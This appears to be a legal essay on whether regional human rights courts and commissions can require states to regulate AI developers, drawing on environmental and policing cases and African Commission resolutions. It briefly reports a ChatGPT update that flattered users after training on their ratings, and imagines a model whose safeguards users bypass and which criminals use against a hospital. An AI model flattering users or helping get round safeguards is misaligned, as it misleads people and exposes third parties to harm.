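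*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is probably more useful for AI. For decades, people dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), a part of Campania. Organised criminal groups did much of it. About 2.9 million people live in the area, where cancer rates are higher and groundwater is polluted, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the judgment, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). The Court unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, singles out the focus on that right as distinctive.

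The European Court of Human Rights considered it enough that the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state itself had identified as affected. They did not have to prove that a particular dump had caused a particular illness. Blackstone Chambers, a set of London barristers, notes that the Court took a precautionary approach, under which scientific uncertainty did not excuse Italy from protecting people. Italy should have found out where the contamination was and how it affected health, then acted on the results and told residents about the risk.

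The remedy was also unusually broad. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights gave the government two years from the date the judgment became final to carry out general measures, including a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform. But the court rejected the complaints of the associations that had joined the case, and did not extend to them the exception it had made for climate change.

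### Glukhin and the lack of a judgment on developers

The Court's best-known case on an AI technology concerns the police. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram. According to Glukhin's account, as reported in Inimõiguste giid's *Glukhin v. Russia*, they identified him with facial recognition software and several days later used a live version to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man protest.

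In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The judgment requires states that use facial recognition to have detailed rules on when and how they use it, with strong safeguards against abuse, and sets an even higher standard for live use. Cocito (2024) points out that the judges considered the technology highly intrusive but did not rule it out altogether.

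The European Court of Human Rights' handling of evidence in Glukhin's case could help later applicants. Glukhin could not easily prove that the police had used facial recognition, but Russia did not deny it, and the Court saw no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him. A person harmed by a commercial AI model would have similar difficulty proving what happened, because the company would hold most of the technical records.

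Otherwise the case is a weak precedent for regulating developers. Russia used the software itself, so the Court could decide the case on the state's duty not to interfere with rights. It did not have to consider what Russia owed people when a private company built or sold such software.

In December 2025 Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the European Court, wrote in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog) that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerned AI "as such". He expects such cases to arrive only after states have applied their own AI rules, and he expects the Court to develop its principles one case at a time. That timing is a problem for people who want the Court to act because a government has not made any rules. The Inter-American and African bodies also appear not to have decided a case about an AI developer, so supporters have to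 argue from older cases about other industries.

### The Americas: divers, a smelter and the climate

*Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988) introduced the due diligence standard. The case concerned a student who never reappeared after armed men seized him in Tegucigalpa in 1981. The Inter-American Court found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority. It added that Honduras would have been responsible even without that finding, because the state had done so little to prevent or investigate the disappearance. Later cases applied this reasoning to companies.

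*Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021) concerned indigenous divers whom private fishing companies had sent deep underwater for lobster with poor equipment and little training. Many came up too fast and suffered decompression sickness, which disabled some and killed others. The case covered 42 victims, including seven who died after a fire on a boat. Honduras had safety rules for the industry but barely enforced them. The Inter-American Court held that states must regulate, supervise and inspect dangerous activities by private companies, and it drew on the UN Guiding Principles to describe what states should demand of them. But Honduras had already accepted responsibility in a settlement, so the judges did not face a government that contested the facts or the cost of regulation.

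Peru did contest its case. The smelter at La Oroya, in the Andes, had released lead, arsenic and other pollutants since 1922, first under private owners, then under the state, and from 1997 under the American-owned company Doe Run. Peru had repeatedly given the company more time to complete its environmental improvements. In November 2023, the Inter-American Court found that Peru had violated the rights of 80 residents, including their rights to health and a healthy environment. Residents had to show that the pollution posed a significant risk, that they had been exposed to it, and that the state had failed in its duty to prevent the harm. As in the Italian case, they did not have to prove that the pollution had caused their individual illnesses.

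The Inter-American Court's Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on the climate emergency goes furthest on what states must require of companies. Chile and Colombia requested the opinion, which was published in July 2025. The Court called for "enhanced" due diligence because the possible harm is so serious and partly irreversible. It said states should pass laws that make companies assess risks to human rights and the climate throughout their value chains, which include suppliers and customers as well as their own operations. Companies should also have to disclose and reduce their emissions. The Court wanted governments to discourage misleading environmental claims and limit undue corporate influence on politics and regulation.

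An AI version of the Court's climate standard would require states to make developers assess dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, reduce the risks they found and stop making misleading safety claims. States would also have to protect their regulators from the companies' lobbying. But the climate standard depends on decades of agreed science and on treaties in which states had already promised to cut emissions. There is much less agreement about the risks of AI, and an opinion on climate change does not establish what level of AI risk is too high.

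### Africa: oil, a massacre and a cargo of toxic waste

The African Commission's main precedent is *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001). A consortium of Nigeria's state oil company and Shell had polluted soil and water in Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta, and soldiers had attacked villages that protested. The Commission found Nigeria responsible for violating several rights, including those to health and a satisfactory environment. It held, citing *Velásquez Rodríguez*, that governments must protect people from damaging acts by private parties.

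The Commission also said that the right to a satisfactory environment requires states to permit independent scientific monitoring of threatened areas, and to require and publish impact studies before any major industrial development. Applied to a new AI model instead of an oil field, this comes close to a duty to require outside testing before release. The case is less helpful as a precedent for purely private conduct, because the state had a majority share in the consortium and its own soldiers did much of the harm.

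The Kilwa decision has the same limitation. In October 2004 Congolese soldiers killed more than 70 people in Kilwa, a town near a mine run by the Australian-Canadian company Anvil Mining. The company's vehicles and aircraft had transported troops. The African Commission held the Democratic Republic of the Congo responsible in a decision that became public in 2017, and recommended 2.5 million dollars in compensation for eight victims and their families. It also criticised the company and urged the government to prosecute those responsible, including company staff.

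An African Court case offers a closer parallel to a country admitting a foreign AI product. In 2006 a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura brought toxic waste to Abidjan, where a local contractor dumped it at sites around the city. In *LIDHO v. Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), the Court found that the state had violated the rights to life and health, among others, by failing to prevent the dumping or deal with it properly afterwards. Although the waste came from abroad, Côte d'Ivoire had to control what entered its territory and what happened to it there. An AI model is harder to inspect than a ship's cargo, however, and a regulator in Abidjan can learn very little about one running on servers in Virginia.

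### From dangerous activities to advanced AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors in Hong Kong, applies these cases to the risk of human extinction. It argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce that risk.

The three authors start from the fact that human rights courts look at the threat to life, not its source. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from a mudslide. A state therefore could not escape its duty by arguing that the danger came from an AI system that no human controlled. The duty also applies before anyone dies, as in cases about rubbish tips and reservoirs. The authors also rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against serious and irreversible harm.

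If this view is right, states must keep assessing the danger, license and supervise developers, and investigate those responsible when AI kills people. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to be required to show, before selling a product, that they understand its possible adverse effects. Druzin and colleagues do not work out what form the regulation should take.

Critics of precaution say it gives up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone rules on existential risk until regulators know more, but reply that even Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

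That may be a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't show that a court would find a violation. In the dangerous-activities cases, it was well understood how methane explodes and reservoirs flood, even if nobody could predict when. There is no similar agreement about how, or whether, AI might cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a police failure to stop a killer, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk". They also cite *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station lost because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. The risk of a nuclear accident is much better understood than that of an AI takeover, so the case is a serious obstacle to their argument.

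The cases fit smaller harms better. If a model gives someone working instructions for a poison, or helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the harm has a known mechanism and particular victims. A court could examine what the government knew and what it could have required of the developer.

The Council of Europe has endorsed much of this more modest version. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, a chapter of its AI handbook, states that governments must protect people from abuses by AI businesses through mandatory human rights due diligence, effective regulation and oversight throughout a system's life. It adds that governments' latitude "could be significantly limited" where AI seriously threatens human rights. But the handbook is a practical guide and does not create new legal obligations, as Whittaker notes in *Council of Europe Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial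 Intelligence*.

### A complaint against the United Kingdom

Suppose a company in London builds a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute finds that users can get around this model's safeguards in an afternoon, and tells the responsible minister. The minister does nothing, and the company releases the model.

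Two complaints could follow. In one, a worried resident of Leeds and a campaign group go to court straight after the release. In the other, criminals use the model six months later to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because doctors cannot see her records, and her son brings a case.

**Victim status.** The resident would probably fail here because she is in no greater danger than anyone else in the country. The campaign group would need the Court to extend its exception for climate associations, which it declined to do in the Italian waste case. The son would qualify, because the Court accepts close relatives as victims when someone has died. Patients of a hospital that criminals had already attacked several times would be somewhere in between, and could compare themselves to residents of the contaminated towns in Campania.

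The applicants must start in the British courts, under the Human Rights Act 1998. The Act lets victims sue a public authority that violates Convention rights, including by failing to act. But section 6 excludes a failure to propose or pass legislation, which is what the applicants are complaining about. No British judge could order Parliament to pass an AI law, but the applicants could challenge a regulator for not using its existing powers, or sue the company for negligence.

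This gap partly helps them, since applicants only have to use effective remedies. In *Burden v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court did not require two sisters to ask a British judge to declare a tax law incompatible with the Convention, because the government could have ignored the declaration. The son could argue that there is no remedy for the lack of an AI law. The government would answer that he should have sued the company. A careful lawyer would probably sue the company anyway, which could add years to the case.

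**Foreseeability.** In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The speech, which Druzin and colleagues quote, proves only that British ministers were aware of the risk in general terms. The institute's findings would be far stronger evidence, much like the 1991 report on the Istanbul tip, because they identify a particular fault in a particular product.

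The son could also cite *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), an earlier case that Britain lost, over police storage of DNA. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility" for balancing them against rights. British governments have often claimed such a role in AI. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Court's registry, opens with that passage from the judgment.

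A knowledge test gives governments an incentive to avoid testing models, because testing creates evidence against them. The words "ought to have known" and the duty to investigate that the Court applied to Italy reduce that incentive. They probably don't remove it, because applicants will usually find it much easier to prove what officials knew than what they should have found out.

**Causation.** According to the Council of Europe, which cites a 2002 British child abuse case, it is enough to show that reasonable measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome" or reducing the harm. The son would therefore not have to prove that regulation would certainly have saved his mother, but he would need evidence that the attackers used this model and that it made a difference. The government would argue that the attackers could have done the same with an American or Chinese model. This defence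 would be strong if equally capable models were freely available to download, but poor if only the London model could have found the weakness.

The government would explain that it had chosen voluntary testing and existing laws because a licensing system might slow useful research or drive companies abroad. The Court is likely to respect that choice. In the Istanbul case, the missing measure was standard equipment that Turkish regulations already required, and experts have not agreed on anything comparable for AI. The son's best argument is therefore that the minister knew of a specific fault and could have pressed the company to fix it before release. He will probably lose if he asks the judges to find that Britain needed a full licensing system.

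So the early complaint would most likely fail on victim status. The later one would most likely fail on causation, or because of the latitude the court allows governments, unless the son had unusually good documents. Even if he won, the government might not comply fully or quickly.

Supporters answer some of these objections by pointing out that before 2024 most lawyers would have expected the Swiss association to lose too. The Court changed its approach because climate change threatens very large numbers of people, including future generations who cannot vote, and because action after the damage comes too late. The same is true of the worst AI risks. But AI lacks an accepted scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings the Court relied on, and a clear international target against which judges could measure a government's efforts. If states agreed on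 thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a later court would have a more definite standard to apply.

A harder objection to answer is that a judgment would come only after the disaster. This objection is decisive for human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Supporters can reply that smaller disasters usually come first, and that a ruling on one of them could force governments to regulate before a larger one. That would work only if a smaller disaster did come first and several years passed before the larger one.

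A better reply may be that the case does not have to reach Strasbourg, because national judges apply the same Convention and can sometimes act sooner. In 2019, more than four years before the Swiss judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on Articles 2 and 8 to uphold an order that the government cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A Dutch court could in principle take the same approach to AI products on sale in the Netherlands. But in London, where the developer is based, section 6 of the Human Rights Act would still prevent a judge from treating the lack of an AI law as a violation.

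## The view that standards and hearings can do it: African and Inter-American work on AI

The African and Inter-American Commissions can take up a subject whenever their members choose, while courts have to wait for a victim, who usually has to spend years in the national courts first. The commissions can pass a resolution about a technology before it has hurt anyone, listen to people who worry about it, and publish rules for governments to adopt. Supporters accept that this work does not bind companies, but argue that it still changes what governments and the public expect of AI developers, especially in countries that have no AI law yet.

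Article 45 of the African Charter explicitly mandates the African Commission to undertake studies, give governments its views, and draw up principles on which they can base their laws. This work could help a small justice ministry that has to write an AI bill in a few months and will probably start from someone else's text. The obvious choice at present is the EU's AI Act, but the EU wrote it for a rich market with well-staffed regulators.

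The model law on access to information that the Commission published in 2013 is a precedent. Only a handful of African countries had an access-to-information law when drafting began in 2010, and more than twenty have one now. National campaigners and foreign donors were also pressing for these laws, so the Commission deserves only part of the credit.

The public sessions of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) also give people who would struggle to meet a minister a chance to speak. According to the ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session* (2025), 1,062 delegates attended the October 2025 session in Banjul, more than half of them from non-governmental organisations. Sixty of these organisations made statements, and thirteen governments used their right of reply. But the attendance list has no category for companies, and none of the ten panel discussions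 was about AI.

In the Americas, the best example of what a hearing can offer is Jessica Lenahan's case, which did not involve technology. In June 1999 her estranged husband took their three daughters in Castle Rock, Colorado, in breach of a restraining order. She called the police repeatedly, they did little, and the girls died that night. The US Supreme Court held in 2005 that the Constitution gave her no right to police enforcement of the order. The Inter-American Commission then heard her complaint and found in 2011 that the United States had violated the American Declaration by failing to protect her and her daughters from a private person.

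The Inter-American Commission could only make recommendations, but it is one of the few bodies that could examine a complaint from a parent who thinks the US government should have regulated a chatbot. The parent would face an obstacle in American courts, because judges there read the Constitution mostly as a limit on government and rarely as requiring the government to protect people from one another.

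### Resolution 473: from weapons to all of AI

The African Commission first addressed AI in the context of weapons. In a 2015 commentary on the right to life, it wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to "meaningful human control". In debates about weapons, this phrase roughly means that a person understands what the machine will do, decides whether to use it and can stop it.

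Six years later the commissioners applied the idea much more widely. In ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (Resolution 473, 2021), they appealed to states to keep all AI with "far reaching consequences for humans" under meaningful human control. They also wanted this to become a recognised human rights principle.

This appeal may come closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything else the two commissions have adopted on AI. It has no exemption for research, unlike the Framework Convention, and it applies to use by armies, ministries and companies. An AI agent that runs a firm's computers for days without anyone checking its work could fall under it. But the commissioners defined control only for weapons. If a developer can switch a model off but cannot predict what it will do, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the developer controls it.

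The other requests in Resolution 473 are more conventional. The Commission called on states to make AI compatible with the Charter, to ensure that people can understand decisions that affect them, and to work towards a comprehensive legal framework. It urged them to adapt imported systems to African needs, and asked the African Union to develop regional rules. It also noted that no comprehensive framework governed AI companies on the continent. The Commission addressed all these requests to governments or regional organisations rather than companies.

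The resolution dates from February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and its preamble reflects the commissioners' concerns at the time about deepfakes, online hate speech, automated content removal and policing. They singled out the algorithms of "Google, Amazon, Facebook and Android", although Android is a Google product.

The Commission has since built on Resolution 473. It cited the resolution when the UN Secretary-General invited views on military AI. According to CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Kampala, a later resolution on elections warned about the risks of AI and disinformation. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but it is hard to show that Resolution 473 contributed much to it, because many governments and donors already wanted one.

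### The draft study of 2025

In the last paragraph of Resolution 473, the Commission committed to a study that would develop guidelines and norms, with help from African experts. Commissioner Solomon Dersso is responsible for the study. The draft took four years, and the Commission asked the public for comments on it in April 2025, as Biometric Update reported in *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*.

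The ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) is more than 140 pages long. Most of it goes through the African Charter right by right, from dignity and fair trial to health and education. Later chapters cover peoples' rights and groups such as women, children and people with disabilities, and the last part deals with governance.

The drafters are hopeful about some uses of AI, such as diagnosing illness in remote areas and predicting harvests, but they warn about mass surveillance, biased policing and the loss of low-skilled jobs. They want practical evidence that AI delivers its promised benefits, and they point out that much of the continent's population has basic needs that AI cannot meet.

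The study's main concern is dependence. Western countries develop most of the technology, according to the study, and Africa plays a marginal part in it, which leaves Africans more exposed when the technology causes harm. Chinese developers now offer an alternative, but a country that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one is still dependent. The study's most distinctive legal claims follow from this concern.

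The draft argues that companies themselves can have duties under the African Charter. The Charter places duties on individuals as well as states, and Articles 27 to 29 list those of individuals, including the duty to exercise their rights with due regard for the rights of others. The draft argues that these duties can bind companies because companies are legal persons. The law already treats a company as a person when it owns land or sues a competitor, so it would be strange to exempt a multinational from a duty to respect other people's rights that binds a street trader.

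The Charter's wording makes this argument harder to defend. The duties in Article 29 include respecting one's parents and supporting them in case of need, so its drafters evidently had human beings in mind. Even if the argument is right, nobody could bring OpenAI before the Commission, which hears complaints only against states.

National judges could use the argument, though, in countries where the Charter is part of domestic law, such as Nigeria. In 2005 a Nigerian federal court, relying partly on the Charter, held that Shell's gas flaring in the Niger Delta violated residents' rights to life and dignity, and ordered the company to stop. The ruling makes it plausible that the Charter can apply to a company, but the flaring continued, so the order did little for the residents.

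The draft also argues that peoples, as well as individuals, have rights over data and over the minerals used in computer hardware. Article 21 of the Charter gives peoples the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources, and obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies. The ACHPR study uses the term "data colonialism" to describe powerful technology companies, mostly from outside Africa, taking African peoples' data for their own gain, often without proper consent.

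The Commission has applied Article 21 to land. Kenya had evicted the Endorois, a community of herders, from around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. In a decision published in 2010, the Commission found that Kenya had violated the Endorois' rights to natural resources and to development, partly because they had too little say and received too small a share of the benefits. The same reasoning could require a company to seek a community's consent before training a model on the community's recordings, and to share the income.

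It is much less clear who would give that consent. The Endorois were a fairly small group with recognised leaders, whereas Wolof has millions of speakers in Senegal, The Gambia and Mauritania, and no single body represents them all. Data also differs from land because a company that copies a radio archive doesn't take the archive away. Any loss would have to come from not being paid or from what the company later does with the model. An individual right to control one's own data avoids the problem of representation, and the Inter-American Court recognised such a right in 2023, in a case about Colombian intelligence agencies spying on lawyers. But that right gives a language community no say over material that contains no personal information.

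The mineral claim has a stronger legal basis, because the mines are on African territory and African governments license them. It also builds on existing work. Dersso (2026), in *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations*, reports that a May 2026 forum in Dakar on the global rush for critical minerals ended with a declaration of principles. But there are several suppliers between a Congolese cobalt mine and an AI developer, so the claim would affect the developer only indirectly.

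The draft keeps Resolution 473's demand for meaningful human control and concludes that Africa needs binding rules on AI. Although this may suggest that soft law isn't enough, supporters would say that binding rules start as soft law. African treaties on the rights of older people and people with disabilities grew out of the Commission's work, and both entered into force in 2024. But governments had adopted the first in 2016 and the second in 2018. If an AI treaty took as long to ratify, the world would be very different by the time it entered into force.

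Civil society also commented on the draft. In *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025), MISA, a group that defends media freedom in southern Africa, called for policies and regulations that protect data privacy and ensure ethical use. It also asked governments to give AI a higher priority in their plans for economic growth. The second request reflects the fact that African organisations often want more AI as well as more control over it. Both requests are sensible, but neither concerns how developers test or secure their most powerful models.

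### Whether the Commission adopted the study

The study is probably still a draft. A library of documents on policing lists it as the ACHPR's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), and the contents page of the copy on the African Legal Information Institute's website has software error messages in place of some page numbers.

The Commission's communiqués separate the documents that commissioners adopted from those they only considered or reviewed. The study appears under neither heading in the communiqué of October 2025. It is also absent from ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), from March, and *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session* (2026), from July. Dersso still listed the study among his current responsibilities in May 2026.

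The 89th session took place in Dakar from 12 to 21 October 2026. At the opening, Senegal's government called for human rights to adapt to AI (Ndongo, 2026, *Droits humains : le Sénégal réclame une adaptation*). The account of the closing in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) focuses on states' periodic reports, many of them overdue, and does not mention the study. This is weak evidence that the study was not adopted, since a short news item could easily leave out an adoption.

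The study's authority depends partly on whether the Commission has adopted it. Once the Commission adopts a text, lawyers can cite it as the Commission's reading of the Charter. If the text is still a draft, a government can reply that it contains the views of some experts and that the commissioners have not agreed to them. Governments would probably make that reply first to the claim that companies have duties under the Charter.

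### Resolutions 630 and 631 and the draft guidelines

The Commission has moved faster on online platforms. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on "community notes", corrections that users write. Two months later the Commission responded with its *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025), or Resolution 630. The Commission expressed deep concern about companies' "recent regress" on information integrity and declared that community notes are no substitute for independent fact-checking.

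In the same resolution, the commissioners say they expect companies that serve Africa to moderate content in African languages, employ enough people to review it and hear appeals, and train their AI systems to cover those languages. Companies should also carry out public human rights impact assessments before they make changes and before risky events, such as elections, health crises or possible conflict. They should give African researchers and institutions access to company data that matches the best standards elsewhere. This probably refers to EU law, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms.

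The commissioners also criticised the "weaponisation" of "a particular social network, and its related AI services". They gave no names, but probably meant X and its chatbot Grok. Grok's developer, xAI, trains frontier models, so this may be the closest the Commission has come to criticising a frontier developer. The commissioners objected to political influence and foreign interference, and did not discuss the model's capabilities.

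The resolution's legal form is weaker than its language, because its expectations for companies appear only in the preamble. The only operative paragraph asks the Commission's Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, to write guidelines that will help states monitor platforms. Resolution 631, also from March 2025, led to a parallel set of guidelines on how platforms operating in Africa should assess "public interest content", a category that could include reliable news and election information.

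In *Intersession Report*, Topsy-Sonoo (2026) asked companies' critics and other interested parties to contribute. The report names two outside partners: Moxxi, a media monitoring group, for Resolution 630, and the SOS Coalition, which campaigns for public broadcasting in South Africa, for Resolution 631. These partners bring expertise that a small, part-time commission would struggle to find on its own, but they also have their own priorities, and both specialize in media.

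In July 2026 the Commission reviewed both drafts but did not adopt them. The first is now titled "Draft Guidelines on Information Integrity and the Responsibilities of Technology Companies Operating in Africa". Resolution 630 had called for guidelines to help states monitor companies, so the new title suggests guidelines aimed more directly at companies. A third draft, on access to data, was open for public comment until 14 July. According to Topsy-Sonoo, it supports access to platform-held data for public-interest research.

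Whether or not companies obey them, these guidelines could help governments make censorship sound respectable by presenting it as monitoring "information integrity". Governments often justify censorship as a fight against false information, and the rapporteur's own report includes examples. In February 2026 Topsy-Sonoo wrote to Gabon about the blocking of Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok and other services, reportedly to stop false information from spreading. In March she wrote to Egypt about a human rights defender charged with spreading false news. She seems aware of the risk, because when she praised The Gambia for opening a centre to respond to misinformation, she added that its measures must not violate free expression.

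Governments can also restrict the consultation that soft law depends on. RightsCon, a large international conference on digital rights, was due to meet in Lusaka in May 2026. Zambia postponed and then cancelled it, and Topsy-Sonoo protested.

### Hearings in the Americas

The Inter-American Commission holds public hearings several times a year, and any organisation can ask for one on a general theme. The organisations that requested the hearing present evidence, government representatives may reply, and the commissioners ask questions. The Commission can use the testimony in its reports, but it does not issue a ruling. It cannot summon a company, and governments can stay away, as the United States did from several hearings in March 2017.

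In 2025 the Commission held a hearing on AI and human rights. At another hearing in August 2026, American lawyers argued that chatbots can violate freedom of thought.

That right has a short legal history, because until recently governments had few ways to control what people privately thought. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, set out its main elements: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for those thoughts or alter them by impermissible means. The last element may be relevant to chatbots. A lonely teenager may confide in a chatbot for months, and if it adapts to what the teenager says, it could change their beliefs without their noticing.

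Lawyers have a strategic reason to rely on freedom of thought rather than free expression. International law allows governments to limit expression for good reasons, but it treats freedom of thought as absolute, so a company's commercial interests could not outweigh it. It is hard to decide which ways of changing people's minds are impermissible, because sermons, novels and advertisements change minds too. If the right is absolute, the line between persuasion and manipulation must be drawn very carefully, and nobody has yet drawn it for chatbots.

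Petitions against the United States also face a specific problem, because they have to rely on the American Declaration. Article IV of the Declaration protects freedom of opinion but does not mention thought, while Article 13 of the American Convention protects "thought and expression". A petitioner would have to argue that freedom of opinion includes protection from manipulation, which is plausible but largely untested.

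American companies would answer that what their chatbots write is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against Character.AI. A mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. Families can therefore sometimes sue a developer directly in domestic courts, whereas the Inter-American Commission would ask whether the government had done enough to protect them.

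This argument may bear more directly on training than any other Inter-American argument about AI. Developers influence how a chatbot treats people partly through the feedback they use to train it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and attributed the fault partly to training on users' ratings of its answers. A government with a duty to prevent manipulation would need to know about such training choices, and could not learn enough by reading a few conversations after release.

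The Commission's special rapporteurs work on AI between hearings. In a 2024 report on digital inclusion and the governance of online content, the office on freedom of expression urged platforms to be more open about how they moderate users' posts, including with automated tools. The rapporteur on economic, social, cultural and environmental rights covers work, health and education, all of which AI can affect. In 2019, that office published a report on business and human rights that collected the region's standards on what states must require of companies in general. A claim about an AI developer could start from those standards.

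Inter-American judges often cite such reports, so a rapporteur's recommendation can later become part of a binding judgment. Standards can also spread from one region to another without a treaty, because the rapporteurs' offices influence one another. The freedom of expression rapporteurs of the UN, the OAS and the OSCE (a European security organisation) have issued joint declarations since 1999, and their African counterpart joined them in 2006.

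### How far these texts reach the training of frontier models

Very little of this work deals directly with training. The table shows how close each of the main African texts comes.

| Text | Status | Main subject | Closest link to the training of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 473 (2021) | Adopted | AI and robotics in general | Meaningful human control over systems with far-reaching consequences |
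| AI study (2025) | Probably still a draft | AI and each right in the African Charter | Consent to the use of data, mineral supply, duties of companies |
| Resolution 630 (2025) | Adopted | Social media and fact-checking | Impact assessments before companies make changes; training in African languages |
| Guidelines under Resolutions 630 and 631 | Drafts, reviewed in July 2026 | Information integrity and public interest content | Mainly indirect, through companies' responsibilities |
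| Guidelines on data access | Draft, comments closed in July 2026 | Access to public and private data | Researchers' access to data held by platforms |

The Inter-American material also deals mainly with other subjects, such as online content and governments' own use of AI. This is largely because the officials who write about AI mostly have mandates on freedom of expression or natural resources, so they approach it through elections, online speech or mining. Neither commission has a rapporteur on dangerous technologies.

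The most useful provision for a regulator may be the one on impact assessments in Resolution 630. It covers companies that provide services in Africa, including OpenAI and Google, and "any changes being contemplated", which includes replacing the model behind a chatbot. A regulator in Accra could turn the provision into a rule that no company may offer Ghanaians a new model until it has published an assessment of the risks to their rights. The assessment could cover elections, an obvious subject, and also whether the model helps criminals break into hospital computers.

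That rule would still leave the regulator with most of the hard questions. Neither Resolution 473 nor Resolution 630 specifies which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, how to test for them or how well a company must guard a model against theft. The AI study has no chapter on these questions. A developer in San Francisco could comply with the Ghanaian rule by writing a short assessment, or avoid it by not offering the model in Ghana. Either way, its training would go on as before. Whether such standards have ever led companies to change more than that is an empirical question.

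Supporters can point out that a general principle can expand quickly, as meaningful human control did in six years. The Commission could next issue a new commentary on the right to life, without needing a new treaty or a victim, to explain what states must do about models that help people build weapons or that operate without supervision.

A draft study can be useful before the Commission adopts it. The Pan-African Lawyers Union has asked the African Court for an advisory opinion on states' duties regarding climate change. Dersso, who also leads the Commission's climate study, drew on its draft to prepare the Commission's legal opinion, which went to the Court in March 2026. The AI study could be used in the same way if an African organisation asked the Court what states owe their people when foreign companies deploy powerful AI. In its present form, it would help the judges far more with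 data, dependence and discrimination than with model safety.

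## The view that these are the wrong venues: time, money and political support

Many sceptics accept that states must protect people from dangerous companies, but doubt that a commission in Banjul or a court in Strasbourg can do much about a company in San Francisco that releases a new model every few months. These bodies usually receive complaints after the harm has occurred and consider them one at a time. They also have few technical staff and uncertain backing from the governments that fund them.

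One argument for this view is a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Human rights complaints tend to come at this later stage, once there is a victim.

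The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in a 1978 article that courts cope badly with "polycentric" problems, such as setting wages and prices, in which each decision changes many others. Judges hear from the parties to a case, but not from everyone else the ruling will affect. Regulating frontier AI looks like such a problem. A strict licensing system in Britain could affect where companies train their models, how soon hospitals get useful software and what Chinese developers do next.

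Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) that human rights treaties contain so many rights, in such general terms, that a government can defend almost any policy by citing one. A minister could cite patients' right to health to justify leaving AI companies alone, or the right to life to justify restricting them. Posner probably overstates this, since courts do rule some policies out. But a duty to protect life gives little guidance to an official who has to decide within days whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

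### How long a complaint takes

The European Court of Human Rights is the fastest of the regional bodies. It now gives priority to "impact" cases, which raise important or complex issues. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026), this has cut the average time for such cases from 64 months to 28, and the Court is aiming for 18. ECHR Blog (2026) puts the earlier figure at 68 months. The Court's backlog fell by 11 per cent in 2025 to 53,450 cases, the lowest number in twenty years, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026).

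A case about a frontier model would probably count as an impact case. Even so, the Swiss climate case took more than three years, and the residents of Campania waited over ten years for the judgment on toxic waste.

Human rights cases in the Americas go first to the Inter-American Commission and then to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and the Commission is usually the slower of the two. The Court took 29 months on average to process a case in 2024, not counting the case's years at the Commission. Residents of La Oroya, Peru, filed their petition about the smelter there in December 2006. The Commission sent the case to the Court almost fifteen years later, and the judgment came in November 2023. Jessica Lenahan's complaint against the United States took about five and a half years at the Commission alone.

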